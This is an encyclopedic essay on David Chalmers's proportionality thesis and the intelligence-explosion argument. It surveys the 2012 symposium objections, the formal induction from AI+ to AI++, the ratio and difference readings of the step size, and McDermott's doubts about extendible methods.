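# Objections to the proportionality thesis: do smarter systems design proportionally smarter successors?

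## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the 2012 symposium on it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level), in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The idea dates from the 1960s. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned it into a numbered argument in *The Singularity*. He considered one assumption the most crucial and named it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds for machines somewhat smarter than people, a long chain of ever smarter machines can follow; otherwise, the chain may stall early. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article, printed a symposium on the article that includes several of the standard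 objections to the thesis, mostly in passing.

### Good's reasoning

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than we can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

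Chalmers spells out a step that Good left implicit. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, the best machine it can design is more intelligent than the best machine people can design. But people designed this machine, so it cannot be more intelligent than the best machine people can design. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Each machine in the sequence is smarter than its maker, but the argument does not establish by how much.

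In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeats a parody of the intelligence explosion argument that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to be better at teaching than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would leave present-day education far behind. Chalmers sees two possible problems with this argument. We may be unable to train a superteacher at all, since no simple extension of ordinary teacher training obviously produces one. And a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague may not be able to produce pupils who are 10% better than the colleague's. Both doubts also apply to machines, since we may be unable to build the first one that surpasses us, and its advantage may not carry over to the machines it builds. Chalmers's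 formal argument addresses each doubt with a separate premise.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. Other writers have used the word more loosely, for any technological change too fast to predict, or more strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Academics mostly ignored the subject before 2010. People discussed it in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers wanted to set the idea out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false and accept the consequences of denying it.

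He needs three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
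3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

For this argument, Chalmers defines intelligence as behaviour and dispositions to behave. He does so to avoid a dispute about machine minds, in which philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block hold that a machine could do everything a human does and still lack understanding or consciousness. Whether or not they are right, a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world.

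"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the total of one "before long" and two "soon after" periods. Chalmers chose these loose ranges deliberately. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but chose decades to be safe.

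These time frames bear on two of the objections. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that the state of existing AI shows the human level to be far off. Chalmers could answer that a long distance counts against a forecast of years, and perhaps of decades, but hardly against one of centuries. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be significant, because human IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture also develops, so these processes would eventually reach AI++ levels without machines. Chalmers replied that three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which would bring people to the level of AI+ but would be nowhere near the distance between a human and a mouse. He saw little reason to expect culture to produce a gain of that size within centuries, and Hanson himself had said that the last comparable gain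 took 100,000 years.

Chalmers supports the first premise, which he calls the equivalence premise, mainly by appeal to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do the same faster. In the symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve only a very few times in the universe, and that any creature able to wonder about the odds would necessarily live somewhere it had evolved. In his reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a supporting role.

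The extension premise, from AI to AI+, depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which are ways of making AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. The amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, depends on the proportionality thesis. Someone can accept the extension premise, agreeing that a better learning algorithm will one day yield a system more intelligent than any human, and still doubt that this system will design a successor that improves on it by a comparable margin.

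### Defeaters and structural obstacles

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an existing capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, and motivational ones, such as a decision by people or AI+ systems not to build successors. If a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion, the argument would amount to the claim that there will be an explosion unless something prevents it. But the definition covers only failures to use an existing capacity, so a machine that lacks the ability to design a better machine is a counterexample to one of the premises, not a defeater.

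Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. When he discussed his article with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, someone asked whether the US government might try to prevent AI because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

An intelligence explosion requires what Chalmers calls a self-amplifying capacity, one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. A structural obstacle is a reason why no such capacity exists, and he lists three. The first is that humans may already be at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence. The second, failure of takeoff, is that higher levels may exist but human intelligence may be too low to begin the process of reaching them. The third, diminishing returns,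 is that people may create systems smarter than themselves, but the gains may shrink with each generation. He considers this perhaps the most serious of the three. He also allows for correlation obstacles, where a capacity such as programming ability explodes but the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems, do not rise with it.

The line between the two categories is not always clear. A shortage of resources may prevent a system from using a capacity, or it may mean that the system never had the capacity, and Chalmers does not sort such cases. For most objections, though, the difference is clear and determines how much they damage his argument. In the symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we are probably living in a simulation, and that its makers are likely to destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them. Chalmers found flaws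 in the reasoning, but he also observed that such a catastrophe is one of his defeaters, so his conclusion would survive it. He cannot give that answer if the proportionality thesis is false. He would then lose his support for the third premise, and with it his reason for expecting AI++ even in a world where nothing goes wrong and everyone wants to continue.

### The symposium

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. There, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the journal, with commentaries from several disciplines and a response from Chalmers. Awret became the guest editor, and Awret (2012) explains in *Introduction* that enough commentaries came in to fill two issues. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, and people from physics, economics, neuroscience, psychiatry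 and half a dozen other fields.

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 articles endorsed the claim that an explosion is likely: those by Marcus Hutter, Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Frank Tipler. About eleven more leaned the same way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical (those by Hanson, Prinz and the philosopher Daniel Dennett), and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical (those by Aleksander, Selmer Bringsjord, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen, Drew McDermott, Chris Nunn and Arkady Plotnitsky). Chalmers leaves out Richard Brown's article, which is about consciousness.

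Only about twelve of the symposium's articles dealt mainly with whether there will be AI or an intelligence explosion at all, so the symposium as a whole was not an attack on the argument. Other articles took up consciousness, personal identity, or how to live alongside superintelligent machines. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which bears closely on the proportionality thesis, the AI researcher Hutter said he aimed to augment Chalmers's article, and asked what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

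Chalmers found that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged his arguments in detail. Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn suggested that intelligence is more than information processing, and feared that AI would lack something essential, which was understanding for Greenfield, embodiment for Heylighen and culture for Nunn. Chalmers replied that he had never equated intelligence with information processing. He said that his argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence", and that engineers can supply a body and a society if those are essential. This is a good answer to the charge that he had misdescribed intelligence, but it does less to support the third premise. The rewritten argument assumes that systems with greater understanding can create systems with still greater understanding, which is the proportionality thesis with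 one word changed.

The three who did engage raised different objections. Plotnitsky doubted the equivalence premise because the brain and its evolutionary history may be too complex to reproduce. Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computing machines can never create machines of a higher computational class, so one of the premises must be false. Awret and Chalmers interpret the objection from McDermott, an AI researcher, differently. Awret classifies him as a critic of extendible methods, and so of the extension premise, whereas Chalmers answers him as a critic of the amplification premise who had misunderstood what extendible methods were for.

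Chalmers thought that nobody in the symposium made the proportionality thesis a main subject. He called this "a mild disappointment", since he was inclined to think that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", the space of possible intelligent systems and the routes between them. His complaint is a little too sweeping. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may lead to diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly denies the thesis, however much space he gave it. Chalmers's reply addresses two of Aleksander's other points but not this one. McDermott had also remarked that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, which bears on the thesis even if he did not put it in those terms.

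Still, nobody in the symposium made a sustained case against the thesis, and a reader who wants one has to assemble it from remarks often made for other purposes. Some of these remarks concern how far a given method of building AI can be extended. Others concern whether a series of improvements converges, whether intelligence has an upper bound, and whether anyone can measure intelligence well enough to call two increases proportionate.

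### The two versions of McDermott's commentary

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who answered McDermott in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, say that the journal printed a faulty draft of his contribution because of a miscommunication between him and the editors. They recommend the corrected version on his Yale web page. Chalmers lists the journal version (pages 167 to 172) in his bibliography, so a sentence he quotes from McDermott may not appear in the same form in the corrected text. The following account of McDermott's views is second-hand, drawn from Chalmers's quotations and from Muehlhauser and Salamon's summary of his formal argument about extendible methods.

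## What the proportionality thesis says and what follows from it

Good's argument sets no minimum for the improvement from one machine to the next, so even an endless series of improvements can stay below a fixed ceiling if they shrink fast enough. Chalmers therefore requires each machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least a set minimum, and the proportionality thesis is his reason for thinking that each machine could be.

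### The argument from AI+ to AI++

Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI1 and its creator, whether human or artificial, AI0. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system is "significantly more intelligent" than another if it is ahead by at least δ. He defines each later system, AI(n+1), as one that an AI(n) has created and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. If AI0 scores 100 on some scale and AI1 scores 110, AI2 must score at least 120 and AI3 at least 130.

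The argument for the amplification premise then has three steps:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI1.
2. For every n above 0, if there is an AI(n), then absent defeaters there will be an AI(n+1).
3. If there is an AI(n) for every n, there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition, because "AI1" is just a name for the first AI+. Step 3 is the claim that enough gains of at least δ will cover the distance from AI+ to AI++. This is true on an ordinary numerical scale if AI++ has a definite score, because repeatedly adding a fixed positive amount eventually exceeds any number.

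Step 2 is where someone could disagree about machines and not just about words. Chalmers derives it from three further claims:

- (a) AI(n−1) created AI(n), and AI(n) is the more intelligent of the two.
- (b) Absent defeaters, AI(n) will use whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems.
- (c) If AI(n) is significantly more intelligent than AI(n−1), it has the capacity to create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AI(n−1) can create.

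Claim (a) repeats the definition of AI(n), and claim (b) repeats the definition of a defeater. Claim (c) is the only substantive one.

Given (c), the chain follows by mathematical induction. AI1 is ahead of AI0 by δ, so by (c) it can create something at least δ better than anything AI0 can create. AI0 created AI1, so AI1 can create something at least δ better than itself, and absent defeaters it will. That system, AI2, is ahead of AI1 by at least δ, so (c) applies to it as well. The same reasoning applies to each later system, so the chain has no last member.

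### The 2010 and 2012 wordings

Chalmers called the assumption behind claim (c) the "proportionality thesis", but his 2010 wording of it goes further than (c). He wrote that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". This covers increases of every size in every system, whereas (c) covers only gaps of δ or more between a machine and its maker. Chalmers did add in brackets that the thesis might cover only "increases of a certain sort".

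In his 2012 reply, Chalmers words the thesis more carefully, dropping "always" and limiting the claim to systems of a certain class. If one system in the class is more intelligent than another by δ, the best system it can design is also more intelligent by δ than the best the other can design. One counterexample is enough to refute the 2010 wording, and it is easy to imagine one, such as a machine that answers every question brilliantly but has no talent for building machines. To refute the 2012 wording, an opponent has to show that the relation fails in every class of systems that people could plausibly start from. Chalmers had already mentioned a similar restriction in 2010, as a fallback for anyone who doubted that the thesis would hold for all possible systems, and by 2012 he had made it part of the thesis.

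The two versions also compare different things. The 2010 version relates intelligence to design capacity. These have no common scale, so it is unclear what would make an increase in one proportionate to an increase in the other. The 2012 version relates a designer's intelligence to the intelligence of the best system it can design, so one scale is enough for both.

Neither wording settles whether δ is a difference or a ratio. If AI1 scores 110 and its creator 100, an increase of δ could mean another 10 points or another 10%. In the induction above, δ is a difference. Shortly afterwards, Chalmers suggests treating it as a ratio, to answer anyone who doubts that the gains in step 3 add up to enough to reach AI++. If AI++ requires some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, repeated multiplication by any fixed number above 1 will reach it. His formal version also uses a ratio.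 In 2012 he reminds McDermott that δ is a minimum difference, but about a page later he discusses the superteacher in percentages.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) draws the same distinction for growth in general. A rise from 1 to 2 units of intelligence matches a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, but a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. People who talk about growth rates usually mean relative growth, and the word "proportionate" also suggests a ratio.

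The ratio reading is more demanding than the difference reading. For a system that scores 1,000, the difference reading requires a successor that scores 10 points higher, which is only a 1% improvement. The ratio reading requires a 10% improvement at that level and every other. A chain of systems that satisfies the ratio reading also satisfies the difference reading, but the reverse isn't true. Evidence that percentage gains fall from one generation to the next would therefore count against the thesis on the ratio reading, but might not on the difference reading.

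### The formal version

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone can compare it across humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any cognitive capacity that allows comparison. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter called this a clever way to avoid defining intelligence and mostly agreed with it, but thought it did not explain what a society of ultra-intelligent beings might look like.

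Let G be a capacity, such as programming ability, on which every system has a positive score. G(a) is the score of system a. G′ is the capacity to create systems with G, and G′(a) is the highest G score of any system that a can create. If a programmer scores 100 and the best system she could build would score 110, her G is 100 and her G′ is 110.

Chalmers says that G strictly tracks G′ in a class of systems if, for any two systems a and b in the class with G(a) greater than G(b),

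G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

On the ratio reading, the proportionality thesis says that if system a is 10% better than system b, then the best system that a can create is at least 10% better than the best system that b can create. "At least" leaves room for growing returns, and Chalmers thinks a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities is likely to bring an increase of significantly more than 10% in the next generation.

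G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system x if it meets two conditions. The first is that G′(x) is greater than G(x), which means that x can create something better than itself. The second is that G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x, meaning those that x leads to through a chain of creations with ever higher G. (The chain has to include x itself, or the proof cannot begin.)

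The proof takes AI0 to be us. By the first condition, we can create a system AI1 with a higher G than ours. Let δ be the ratio G(AI1)/G(AI0), which is greater than 1. By strict tracking, G′(AI1) is at least δ × G′(AI0). Because AI0 can create AI1, G′(AI0) is at least G(AI1). Putting the two together, G′(AI1) is at least δ × G(AI1), so AI1 can create a system AI2 whose score is at least δ times its own. The same reasoning takes AI2 to AI3 and so on, and after n generations

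G(AI(n)) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI0).

Since δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any number. Absent defeaters, then, G rises without limit.

The proof needs both conditions. Suppose that every system can create successors at most 90% as good as itself. Strict tracking still holds, because a system with twice the G of another can create successors twice as good as the other's, but each generation is worse than the one before. Proportionality concerns how one designer's advantage over another carries over to their successors, and it does not imply that any designer can surpass itself.

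*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues that no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. It measures a machine's intelligence by the computable ordinals the machine knows. Ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity, and an ordinal is computable if a program can compute an ordering of that length. Suppose that machine S1 designs machine S2. Presumably S1 knows S2's code and knows that S2 is truthful about mathematics. S1 can then use the code to work out which ordinals S2 knows, trust all of them, and describe a larger one. So S2 is less intelligent than S1, provided that a more intelligent machine always knows ordinals at least as large as a less intelligent one does. Two machines might escape this result by each writing part of a third and keeping that part secret from the other, so that neither knows the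 whole code.

If the argument is sound, it refutes the first condition but doesn't affect strict tracking, so in Chalmers's terms takeoff fails. But the assumption that designers know their designs to be truthful is very strong. People who train a neural network have its complete code but no proof that it never asserts a falsehood. The measure is also far from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. A machine that knows smaller ordinals than its designer might still be much better at designing machines. Chalmers made a similar complaint about Bringsjord's appeal to computational classes, since mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class.

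An explosion in G would matter to people only if it also increased capacities they care about. Chalmers uses H for such a capacity, for example some specific reasoning ability, and requires only that G loosely track H, meaning that for any level of H there is some level of G above which every system in the class has at least that much H. H need not rise in proportion to G. If H rose 100-fold only when G rose 1,000-fold, H would still explode, some generations later than G.

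### How many generations it takes

Chalmers calculates that if superintelligence requires a 100-fold increase in G, log_δ(100) generations are enough. With a δ of 1.1, where each system's G is 10% higher than its maker's, that is 49 generations after rounding up, and a 1,000-fold increase takes 73. If δ is instead a fixed gain of 10 points on a scale where humans score 100, a 100-fold increase from 100 to 10,000 takes 990 generations.

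The number depends heavily on the size of the first step and on the reading of δ:

| First gain over a human score of 100 | Ratio: 100-fold | Ratio: 1,000-fold | Difference: 100-fold | Difference: 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (1%) | 463 | 695 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| 10 points (10%) | 49 | 73 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 50 points (50%) | 12 | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |
| 100 points (100%) | 7 | 10 | 99 | 999 |

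Chalmers suggests that 100 generations, for example, might be enough. A hundred improvements of 10% multiply the original score by almost 14,000. A hundred improvements of 10 points raise it from 100 to 1,100, which is only 11 times the human score. A hundred generations are therefore more than enough on the ratio reading, but on the difference reading they are enough only if the first AI+ is about twice as intelligent as its makers. All these figures assume a scale on which "100 times human" is meaningful and a system with that score would count as superintelligent.

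The induction counts generations, not years, so it cannot support the words "soon after" in the amplification premise. Chalmers acknowledges this and adds the assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so that later steps will take less time than the step from humans to AI+. Each generation can take about seven months if 49 must fit into 30 years, but only about eleven days if 990 must.

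Growth by a constant ratio can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, whereas intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20. Someone could accept the proportionality thesis and still expect such an increase to take centuries, because each system might need years to design and build the next.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies this variable, which he calls the generation time, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however quickly the gains grow from one generation to the next. If it shrinks towards zero fast enough, capability can become infinite in finite time even when each generation adds only a fixed amount. On this account, a chain that meets only the difference standard could overtake one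 that meets the ratio standard if its generations became short enough. Chalmers does not need capability to become infinite, but he does need enough generations to fit into a few decades, and the proportionality thesis has no bearing on whether they will.

### The weaker assumptions Chalmers would accept

The full thesis is stronger than the conclusion requires, and Chalmers goes through several ways of weakening it. He can restrict it to a single value of δ. If the first AI+ is 10% better than its makers, the argument requires only that 10% advantages carry over from one generation to the next, not that advantages of 1% or 300% do. He can also limit the number of generations. An opponent then has to argue that the process stops before it reaches superintelligence, whether that takes 49 generations or some other number, and not just that physics must stop it eventually.

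To restrict the thesis to one class of systems, Chalmers needs a property φ (phi) such that any AI(n) with φ can produce an AI(n+1) with φ, and such that people can produce an AI+ with φ. The property might be a certain kind of architecture. This restriction concedes a lot, since the thesis can now be false of nearly every possible machine. It also makes the claim hard to test until someone says what φ is. Suppose φ is just the ability to create a significantly more intelligent system that also has φ. Then every system with φ can produce a better one by definition, and the only question left is whether people can build the first. So the restriction helps Chalmers only if he can describe φ in some other way and give a reason to think that systems of that kind pass their advantages on to their successors.

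Another way to weaken the thesis is to replace intelligence with another capacity. Chalmers finds it reasonable to suppose that people can create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems can create still better programmers. He also allows that two capacities could explode together when neither would alone. For example, programming ability might stall without mathematical ability, while high levels of both lead to significantly higher levels of each.

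A system far less intelligent than a person could start the chain if it were able to improve itself or design a better system, and the process would pass through AI and AI+ on its way to AI++. Chalmers's theoretical example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program. He thought humans were still the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and in 2012 he noted that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory.

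### Intelligence and design skill

Besides upper limits and diminishing returns, Chalmers notes that the thesis might fail if intelligence correlates poorly with design capacity, since a more intelligent system would then not necessarily be a better designer. This would weaken the argument even if intelligence had no limit and never became harder to increase.

A more intelligent person can be worse at designing intelligent systems, and Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis illustrates this. He argues that relatively small differences in design capacity among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example is about design capacity, while the thesis is about intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were arguably more intelligent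 than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. If greater intelligence brought greater design capacity, Chalmers would have to explain why they did not build computers too.

Chalmers could reply that the argument works equally well if "design capacity" replaces "intelligence". Thorstad anticipates this reply but thinks the example still fails for two reasons. First, it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design capacity, so the example does not show a designer passing that capacity on to its creation. Second, it is not obvious that Turing was only slightly better than the average person at designing machines. His achievements give good reason to think he was far better, in which case a large difference in design capacity led to a large difference in results.

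Thorstad is right about the example, because strict tracking compares the size of an advantage with the size of its effect, and nobody has an independent measure of Turing's advantage. But removing this evidence for the thesis doesn't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad's point about intelligence also applies only to the version of the argument in which intelligence is the capacity that amplifies itself.

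*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. He thinks the idea of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence to do it. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to write a better chess program. As an example of the confusion, Walsh cites Chalmers's statement that if people produce AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and reach AI+. But Chalmers makes that statement in support of the extension premise, and in it people make the improvements, so it assumes nothing about whether machines can improve themselves. Walsh's distinction is a stronger objection to claim (c), which assumes that a more intelligent system has a greater capacity to create intelligent systems.

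Chalmers's best defense against both critics is to switch from intelligence to programming ability. A machine with more programming ability is better at writing programs by definition, so he no longer has to assume that skill at one thing brings skill at another. He still has to assume that a better programmer can write a program that is itself a better programmer by a comparable margin. That is not obvious, because creating a better programmer, unlike writing a better database, may depend on ideas about learning or on the results of long experiments, and a 10% advantage in writing code may help little with either.

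Even if design skill amplifies itself, G may not track H, which is Chalmers's correlation obstacle in formal terms. He calls the strength of such correlations a substantive open question, and says those found among humans may not hold for artificial systems. For instance, he expects intelligence to correlate fairly well with a capacity to calculate, but less well with a capacity for wisdom.

His partial answer is that G need not track H itself, as long as it tracks the capacity to create systems with H. He does not find it especially plausible that better designers are happier, but he finds it somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. If they are, happiness could also explode, either in the main line of descent or in a line of offshoots, provided the designers chose to create happy systems. The same would apply to medical or diplomatic skill, which a designer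 could lack and still build into another system.

An opponent who argues that clever systems may be poor designers therefore has to go further. They can deny that any capacity people can give a machine, including design skill, amplifies itself for as many generations as superintelligence requires. Or they can grant an explosion of design skill but deny that it would extend to the abilities people care about, even through systems built for that purpose. Chalmers has to give a reason to believe in strict tracking for some specific capacity. His formal analysis shows what would follow from strict tracking, but strict tracking is a claim about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and his only specific case for it is the difference between Turing and an average person.

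## Extendible methods and McDermott's case against them

The proportionality thesis applies only once people have built a machine more intelligent than themselves. The extension premise is that they will do so soon after there is AI. Chalmers believes this premise because he expects people to build AI by a method they can keep improving.

### The step from AI to AI+

His starting point is the way computer products age. Each one becomes obsolete soon after its release because someone brings out a better one, and he expects the same to happen to the first human-level AI. Chalmers sets the argument out in three steps and a conclusion:

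1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.

Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition of an extendible method. If a method is easy to improve, people will soon be able to improve it, and the improved method will yield more intelligent systems because that is what "extendible" means. Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has to doubt step 1.

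Step 3 is a little less automatic than this suggests. AI only has to match an average human, whereas AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one. Suppose a new learning algorithm produces a system as intelligent as an average person. Within a year, engineers improve the algorithm enough to match a good physicist, but nothing they try after that improves it further. The method fits the definition of extendible, because they easily extended it to produce a more intelligent system, yet they have no AI+. Step 3 is automatic only if "extendible" means extendible past the top of the human range. Step 1 then becomes the claim that people will be able to push the method that first produces AI at least that far.

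The word "easily" matters too, because "soon after" means within decades. A method that people could improve only through two centuries of hard work would not support the premise, even if it eventually led to AI+.

### Which methods people can extend

Chalmers does not think that every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. Biological reproduction, the standard method, has produced human-level intelligence billions of times, but he points out that better sex would not give people more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible, but for now there is no obvious way to get more than human-level intelligence from it.

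Brain emulation has a similar problem. Once an emulation is accurate enough to behave like the original brain, further accuracy only makes it a better copy, so even a perfect emulation of an average person would have only average intelligence.

Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue that there will be AI, but he doubts that emulation by itself will lead to AI+. These positions are consistent, because the equivalence premise is only that there will be AI, by whatever route. Still, he cannot defend the extension premise by arguing that people will reach AI+ by continuing with emulation.

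Chalmers deals with the problem by also allowing AI to come from a non-extendible method, provided that method soon leads to an extendible one. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware or in large clusters might find an extendible method much sooner than people would, although they would be looking for something people had failed to find. Engineers might also modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent. If that worked, emulation would itself become extendible, but we can't assume that a brain allows many such improvements. Experiments on emulations might also explain how human cognition works, and that explanation might show how to build something better.

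The fallback changes step 1 slightly, because a method that leads to an extendible method need not be extendible itself. The AI and the AI+ may therefore come from different methods. The conclusion can still follow, but only if people both discover a new method and improve it in the decades after the first AI.

Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible methods. In direct programming, people write an AI's program from scratch, perhaps with a large database of knowledge about the world. In machine learning, they build a system with a learning algorithm and expose it to an environment it can learn from. In artificial evolution, they repeatedly vary a population of AI systems and select the best. Chalmers argues that a directly programmed AI would be open to improvement in several respects, as almost every program so far has been. If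 AI came from learning or evolution, people could probably improve the algorithm and extend the process.

Almost every program can be improved in some respect, but this does not show that an AI program could be made more intelligent. Programmers who improve a spreadsheet usually make it faster, remove errors and add functions. Chalmers himself stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, and a program with fewer errors or more functions may not be more intelligent either.

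Chalmers's own account of the history of AI also counts against easy extension. He says that the pioneers of a method have repeatedly made optimistic predictions, and that disappointment and reassessment followed. This happened, he says, with direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, all of which he later calls extendible. He takes the history as a reason for caution about whether and when people will reach AI. But a method that disappoints after a good start is also one that people could extend only for a while.

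A defender can answer that those methods stalled far below the human level, whereas the extension premise concerns a method that has already reached it. Such a method must have overcome whatever stopped the earlier ones, and it would be a strange coincidence if it stalled just as it reached the human level. Chalmers makes a similar point about three ways to resist step 1. People might be as intelligent as anything can be. They might be at a local maximum, meaning that more intelligent systems are possible but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. Or the limit on what people can create might be exactly the human level. He grants that any of these could be true but finds none of them very plausible in advance.

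The coincidence would be less strange if the method depended on copying people. A system that learned only by imitating human writing might stall near the level of the best writers, for much the same reason that an emulation stalls at the level of the brain it copies. That reason would not apply to a system that learned by trial and error. So the coincidence argument gives some support to step 1, but how much depends on where the method gets its intelligence, and Chalmers's three broad categories do not settle that.

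Machine learning now matters most of the three, because developers use it to build the leading AI systems. Its record since 2010 broadly fits Chalmers's description. Developers have repeatedly improved their learning algorithms and extended the training, which has made the systems far more capable. That is better evidence for extendibility than he had when he wrote. But developers also used steeply rising amounts of computing power and data to achieve these gains, so it is debatable whether the method was easy to improve. Success so far also cannot establish that the same method will produce a system more generally intelligent than any human, as step 3 requires.

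Even if step 1 is false, AI+ might arrive by another route. Chalmers suggests that people might enhance their own brains through genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants. They might also use tools so sophisticated that the tools become part of their minds, which he and the philosopher Andy Clark call the extended mind. He stipulates that "human level" means today's human level, and that a cognitive system with non-biological components counts as artificial. A person with a powerful enough brain implant would therefore be an AI+, even though nobody had first built an AI and then extended the method. He expects this route to be a first stage at best, because a biological core is likely to limit speed and may also limit intelligence.

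### McDermott's objection to unlimited extension

In the symposium, McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument relies on extendible methods, and that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had misunderstood the role of these methods, which support the extension premise and not the amplification premise. For the extension premise, "small finite extendibility is enough", because a method only has to get people from AI to AI+. Chalmers thinks it likely that systems will keep finding new and better methods as they become more intelligent, and he never expected a single method to lead all the way from AI to AI++.

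This is a good answer to the objection as he states it. Even if every method has a limit, the extension premise can still be true, provided the right method's limit lies beyond the most intelligent human. But McDermott also seems to have doubted that particular methods are extendible at all. According to Awret, he argued against all three of Chalmers's candidates and considered hardware as well as software.

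McDermott's doubt about direct programming does little to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. Awret says that Schmidhuber, one of the symposium's firmest believers in such an explosion, shares the doubt. Chalmers himself had written that direct programming was unlikely to be the successful route to AI.

McDermott also denied that artificial evolution is extendible, and Awret suggests comparing his arguments with those of Shulman and Bostrom. The comparison is useful, but Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with whether artificial evolution could produce AI at all. The extension premise applies only if there is AI, so McDermott has to explain why artificial evolution could not go further once it had produced AI, and the rarity of intelligence in the universe does not explain that.

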